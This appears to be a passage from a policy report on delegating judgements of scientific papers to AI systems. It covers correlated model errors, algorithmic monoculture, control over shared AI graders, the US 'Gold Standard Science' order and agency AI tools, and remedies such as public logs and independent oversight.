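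These rights may change. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early draft by the member states appeared to drop that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The UK has already replaced Article 22 with new provisions, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

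Defamation law protects reputations, so it gives authors much more protection against accusations of fraud than against criticism of a paper. "The authors invented their data" is a statement of fact that a court can find false, while "this trial is at high risk of bias" is almost certainly an opinion. In 2024 a US federal judge dismissed the defamation claims that Harvard professor Francesca Gino had brought against the academics behind the blog Data Colada. They had published evidence that someone had tampered with data in her papers, and the judge treated their conclusions largely as opinions based on evidence they had disclosed.

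Authors may find it easier to sue over AI critiques in England. The Defamation Act 2013 protects honest opinion, but the defence can fail if the publisher did not hold the opinion. A project that posts thousands of critiques without reading them might struggle to show that it held the opinions in them. The author would still have to prove serious harm to their reputation. Disclaimers can also defeat a claim. In 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, partly because the company warned users that its answers could be wrong. Winning damages would not change a rating in a systematic review.

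### Appeals as a way to stall

An appeal process that protects honest authors also lets anyone with a bad paper delay its correction. The statcheck developers' private letters had produced no documented corrections, and journals already take years over some well-founded complaints. The German Psychological Society wanted authors to have a chance to comment first but set no deadline, so an author who never replied might have kept a genuine error off PubPeer indefinitely. In Tsang's *Innovator Story*, Nuijten questioned whether a critic should need permission to criticise a published paper. Paper mills could also use language models to write fluent appeals for every paper they have sold.

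Honest appeals also take time to handle. If one in ten of the 50,845 papers Hartgerink checked had drawn a reply, and each reply had taken 20 minutes to assess, the task would have taken about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. A doctoral student could not have done that alongside a thesis. Anyone who plans to publish automated verdicts in bulk should therefore limit the number to what they have time to review.

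Appeals should have deadlines, which would remove much of the risk that authors use them to stall. A critic could send a recalculated p-value to the authors, wait three weeks and then publish it with any reply. Journals could allow one appeal per verdict and require it to identify a factual mistake or missing evidence. They could also leave an expression of concern in place while they consider the appeal, so that authors gain nothing by delaying. A classifier's score needs more caution, because authors cannot usefully respond until somebody has found a specific fault in the paper. The journal should look for that fault before it publishes anything, and should have its own deadline for telling the authors if it finds none.

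## Who gains power when the judging is delegated?

When journals, review teams and government agencies delegate judgements to the same few AI systems, power shifts to the people who can change those systems or choose which papers they check. Mistakes also become harder to correct by majority vote, because different language models often go wrong on the same cases. The US government has asked its agencies to explore AI tools for implementing scientific standards, but the health department's latest report lists none in use for grading published findings.

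### Why five models are not five opinions

Suppose five reviewers independently judge whether the Larkfield trial is sound, and each of them is wrong about 20% of trials. A majority vote goes wrong only when at least three of them err on the same trial:

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If five reviewers each misjudge a paper 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If five copies of one model with the same error rate replace them and always give the same answer, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. Readers may also trust that vote more because it is unanimous.

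Five different models would fall somewhere in between. Suppose each still misjudges 20% of trials, but half of those errors come from a weakness all five share. The majority is then wrong about 11% of the time, and adding more models with the same weakness could not bring this below 10%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer that most of 100 people had chosen as correct, then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

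effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. It judged 72.0% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

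Using models from different developers did little to prevent similar errors. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Comparing sentences is much simpler than grading a trial, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 71 models answering four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so progress in AI may not solve the problem.

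Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. The marker gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted any mistake it had made itself. The same bias could inflate scores in tests where other AI models mark AI reviewers, such as the October 2026 test on clinical papers.

Some of the agreement between AI models may only mean that certain questions are hard for everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If several forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even if they had never shared any information.

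When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it reversed. Analysing only OpenAI's models, however, hid their shared errors, because the questions they all got wrong simply looked hard. Those errors showed up only after the researchers added other developers' models.

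It makes no difference to Larkfield's authors whether several models misjudged the trial because it was hard or because they had learned from the same data, but it matters to an editor who wants to prevent such mistakes. A human reviewer may catch an error that comes from shared training, but will probably struggle with a trial that is hard for everyone. Kohli tried to separate the two causes by comparing sentence pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall.

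### One judge for everyone

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each decision-maker's own judgement.

Their model is about two firms that each hire one applicant, but it also fits two funders that each choose a published finding to build on. Suppose only one of three findings is real. Each funder's own reviewers rank it first 60% of the time, and an AI does so 70% of the time. When the real finding is not first, it is equally likely to be second or third. The funders choose in random order and cannot pick the same finding.

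- **Separate reviewers.** The first funder picks the real finding 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second picks it 70% of the time, because one of the false findings is gone. Somebody funds the real finding in 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% of cases.
- **A shared AI ranking.** The funders take the top two findings on one list, so somebody funds the real one in 70% + 15% = 85% of cases.

Each funder still improves its own chances by switching to the AI ranking, whatever the other does. So both switch, and both end up slightly worse off.

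The loss here is small and arises because the funders cannot choose the same finding. Review teams can all accept the same trial, so the result does not apply directly to grading. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a different model of hiring and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

Even when the average loss is low, particular people can lose heavily. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often every decision-maker rejects the same person with how often that would happen if their decisions were unrelated. Suppose five journals each wrongly reject 20% of sound papers. If they screen independently, all five reject about one sound paper in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If they all use the same program, all five reject one in five, which is 625 times as many.

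In experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data reliably led systems to fail more of the same people. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how each user adapted it. Two publishers that build on the same model may therefore differ more in their judgments than two that train separate models on the same list of retracted papers.

### Who can change a verdict

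The people who control a shared judge can also change thousands of verdicts at once. The table shows how each group might affect the invented Larkfield trial.

| Who | Means of control | Possible effect on Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Training and updates | A new version treats missing details as serious flaws, and the trial's rating falls |
| Tool vendors | Instructions, thresholds and ranking rules | A literature assistant starts to favour famous authors, and the trial drops out of short answers |
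| Publishers | Access to papers and choice of what to screen | The publisher blocks AI tools from the full text, so they see only the abstract |
| Standard-setting bodies | Definitions and decision rules | A new rule changes how far one biased trial can lower a grade |
| Governments | Funding conditions, legal definitions and choice of what agencies check | An agency gives less weight to trials without public data |

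The tool's owner can alter the grades of many drugs by changing one number. In the earlier example, a rule lowers the grade for pelorine because Larkfield, rated at high risk of bias, supplies more than half the weight. If the owner raises the threshold from half to 70%, the grade goes back up, and so does the grade of every other drug in the same position. The owner may have good scientific reasons for the change, but nobody has reread a trial. An organisation that relied on human raters would have to retrain them all to get the same effect.

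Anyone who chooses which papers an AI tool checks can influence the result without altering the tool. Suppose an official has 20 studies of a pesticide, ten that found harm and ten that did not. If the official checks only the ten that found harm and sets aside three in which the tool reports a serious mistake, the balance shifts to seven against ten, even if the tool is right about all three.

Companies also have motives to influence verdicts, since a vendor might sell its tool to drug makers whose trials the tool grades. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a vendor biasing its tool for a customer, but outsiders who cannot see the tool's instructions would find it hard to detect one.

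### The US policy on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order covering the science that federal agencies produce or use. The order gives officials no power to retract a journal article, but it can affect how much an agency relies on one, which is a form of reweighting.

The order cites falling public confidence in scientists, a reproducibility crisis, and faked data in federally funded research. It also accuses agencies of misusing science. In one of its examples, the fisheries service based an opinion about North Atlantic right whales on a worst-case projection that it considered "very likely" wrong, and a court later overturned the opinion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the policy in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly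 confronts the reproducibility crisis*. The government has a point about replication, since SCORE replicated only about half of the claims it tested on new data.

The order sets nine standards. Science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own findings, built on hypotheses that a test could disprove, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Each agency head must also choose a "senior appointee", in practice a political appointee, to run the process that investigates alleged violations and corrects scientific information. The appointee may consult scientific experts but doesn't have to.

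A month later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or OSTP (2025), issued guidance saying that agencies "should explore the use of artificial intelligence" to implement the standards. Its examples include checking protocols, quantifying uncertainty, detecting bias in peer review and managing disclosures of conflicts of interest. AI takes up only a small part of the guidance, although a news report by Reilly (2025) put it in the headline, *Implementation of Trump's science executive order prioritizes AI*.

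None of OSTP's examples is a verdict on a published finding. But the guidance requires agencies to develop standardised measures of how well their science meets the nine standards, using technology where practicable. Such a measure would become a grade if officials used it to decide which studies to rely on.

An AI system's verdict on whether a paper is reproducible would also depend on whose definition it applied, because a paper can meet one definition and fail another. OSTP calls a finding reproducible if independent researchers can confirm it by several methods, while SCORE used the word to mean getting the published result again from the original data.

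The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, published its plan in August 2025. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said in *NIH Publishes Plan to Drive Gold Standard Science* (2025) that the aim was to make findings "objective, credible, and accessible to the public". NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) mostly describes existing policies. According to WashU Libraries' *Federal Agencies Respond to "Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*, the plans released by nine agencies and departments also mostly described existing policies.

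The NIH proposal closest to an AI judge is a sample evaluation plan. It would apply text mining and predictive models to grant applications, reviewers' comments and published papers, partly to count how many NIH-funded studies meet standards for their protocols. NIH was also considering reducing official control over its own researchers' papers. It would check only that the papers complied with policy and would no longer approve their scientific content.

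In September 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2026), reported on its agencies' progress:

| Tool and agency | Status | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa 4.0, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | In use, open to all staff | General internal assistant |
| CHIRP, NIH | In use | Can summarise papers, analyse information and review grant materials |
| Proposal summaries, ARPA-H (a health research funder) | Pilot | Organises proposals for experts, who make all evaluation decisions |
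| Preclearance AI Review Tools, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | In development | Reviews scientific quality, apparently of CDC's own drafts |
| AI for the Community Guide, CDC | Under evaluation | Would help with systematic reviews of public health programmes |

The tools in use could still influence a judgement, for instance if a summary fails to mention that a trial has missing data. HHS gives no accuracy figures for any of the tools.

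Critics mainly object to the power of political appointees. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, points out in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that a political appointee would decide when findings need correcting. More than 6,000 scientists, academics and physicians signed a protest letter, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science — literally*.

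The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) warns in *Trump's Scientific "Gold Standard" Sets Absurdly Low Bar* (2025) that very few studies meet all nine standards, so appointees could reject good research for missing one. The order does not require them to reject such research, but it gives them a lot of discretion over how much it should count. PEER goes too far when it says appointees will make every decision about scientific information, since the order puts them in charge of alleged violations.

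PEER is also partly right that there is no way to appeal. The order links corrections to the procedures of an older law, the Information Quality Act, and the FDA lets scientific disputes go to its commissioner's office. But the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, and the FDA commissioner is a political appointee too.

AI would make it much easier for officials to discount a body of research for political reasons. They used to need experts to find its faults, but an AI checker that reports at least one mistake in nearly every paper could list faults in an afternoon. No agency has reported doing this.

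Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, recommend two safeguards that would help. The seven signatories, who include the editor of *Nature*, want agencies to hold criticisms of a study to the same standards as the study itself. They also want agencies to apply the nine standards mainly to findings that several kinds of study support, and less to single papers. They note that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not each meet every standard, but together they establish the link.

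Governments can also pressure journals without AI. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (September 2026) listed a news item about a Justice Department official who had questioned journals about "partisan" views.

### How authors and sponsors adapt

Once authors know how a journal or agency judges papers, they start to write with that process in mind. This can improve research. Inconsistent p-values became rarer at the journals that adopted statcheck, a program that recalculates reported numbers, and the easiest way to pass its check is to report the correct ones.

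When a system reads only a paper's text, researchers can more easily win a favorable judgment without doing better research, because the system cannot check whether they did what they describe. The risk is greater if the system responds to features unrelated to quality, such as writing style, which was correlated with the replication model's predictions.

Tailoring a paper to an AI judge brings a greater reward when everyone uses the same judge, because the paper then does well everywhere. With several different judges, a paper written for one may do badly with the rest. Large sponsors would probably benefit most from a single judge, because they have more money at stake than a hospital like Larkfield and more staff to study what kinds of papers it rates highly.

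### Authority was already concentrated

Even without AI, authority to judge science is partly concentrated in a few people and shared rules. A journal's editor can retract a paper almost alone, and GRADE's low starting grade for observational studies affects evidence on diet, pollution and many other subjects. Human judges also share errors. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people was equivalent to only four to six independent votes on the sentence tests, though that is still about twice as many as the panel of nine models.

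AI tools could weaken these authorities by letting outsiders check their work. An AI system can rate a trial in minutes and at little cost, so a patients' group that doubts a Cochrane review could now afford to recheck every trial in it and send the review team the passages in dispute.

This argument has force, but an outsider who uses the same model as the journal will tend to miss the same mistakes. The outsider may also lack access to the full papers, and the journal can ignore any complaint. So cheap tools spread the power to criticise much further than the power to decide. Cochrane and the GRADE Working Group also publish their methods, whereas a vendor can change its model's instructions at any time without telling anyone.

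### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | Main cost | What it would prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent judges | More checks, and human time to settle disagreements | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that all the judges share |
| Published rules | Easier gaming, and resistance from vendors | Hidden thresholds and unannounced changes | Misreadings of a paper |
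| Public logs | Record-keeping, and harm to authors from false flags | Selective checking that nobody notices | Bias in the model itself |
| Separate owner and user | An extra organisation to fund, and slower repairs | One party controlling both the tool and its targets | Shared errors, or collusion |

Extra models are cheap but add little independence. Running five models on 10,000 papers would cost $100,000 at $2 a check. In Kohli's test, the first five models supplied 90% of the independence of all nine. A human reviewer would add a more independent opinion, but would need about 4,700 hours to review all 10,000 papers at 28 minutes each.

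An editor could use the models to decide which papers a person should check. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and 63% of the time when they did not. But they disagreed on 68% of the sentence pairs, so people would still have had to judge most of them. Using less similar models would help, because if the average correlation between errors fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine models would be worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that equally accurate models with different errors often exist, but ordinary training often fails to produce them unless developers aim for variety.

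The US order already requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information where they can. This might cover an AI grader that an agency used to support a major policy. But the order exempts confidential business information, which could let a vendor keep its model secret. It also exempts risk models that agencies use to choose enforcement targets, so the public might never see the rules of a program that picks laboratories to investigate.

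A public log would record every check, including those that found nothing, along with the model version, the instructions and the person who ordered it. In the pesticide example, anyone could see that the official had checked ten studies, all of which had found harm. To avoid repeating the statcheck episode of 2016, an agency could publish its selection of papers immediately and hold back the individual flags until the authors had replied.

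With owner and user separated, the company behind a tool would not choose which papers it checks, and neither the company nor the user would hear appeals. In a US agency, the senior appointee could still ask for a check, but an outside body would select comparable studies from both sides of the question. The same body could run the spot checks and "error bounties" (rewards for finding mistakes) that Lupia and colleagues suggest. It would need its own budget and protection from dismissal, which an agency is unlikely to grant voluntarily. A log is easier to introduce because an agency can start one without creating a new institution or seeing inside a commercial model.
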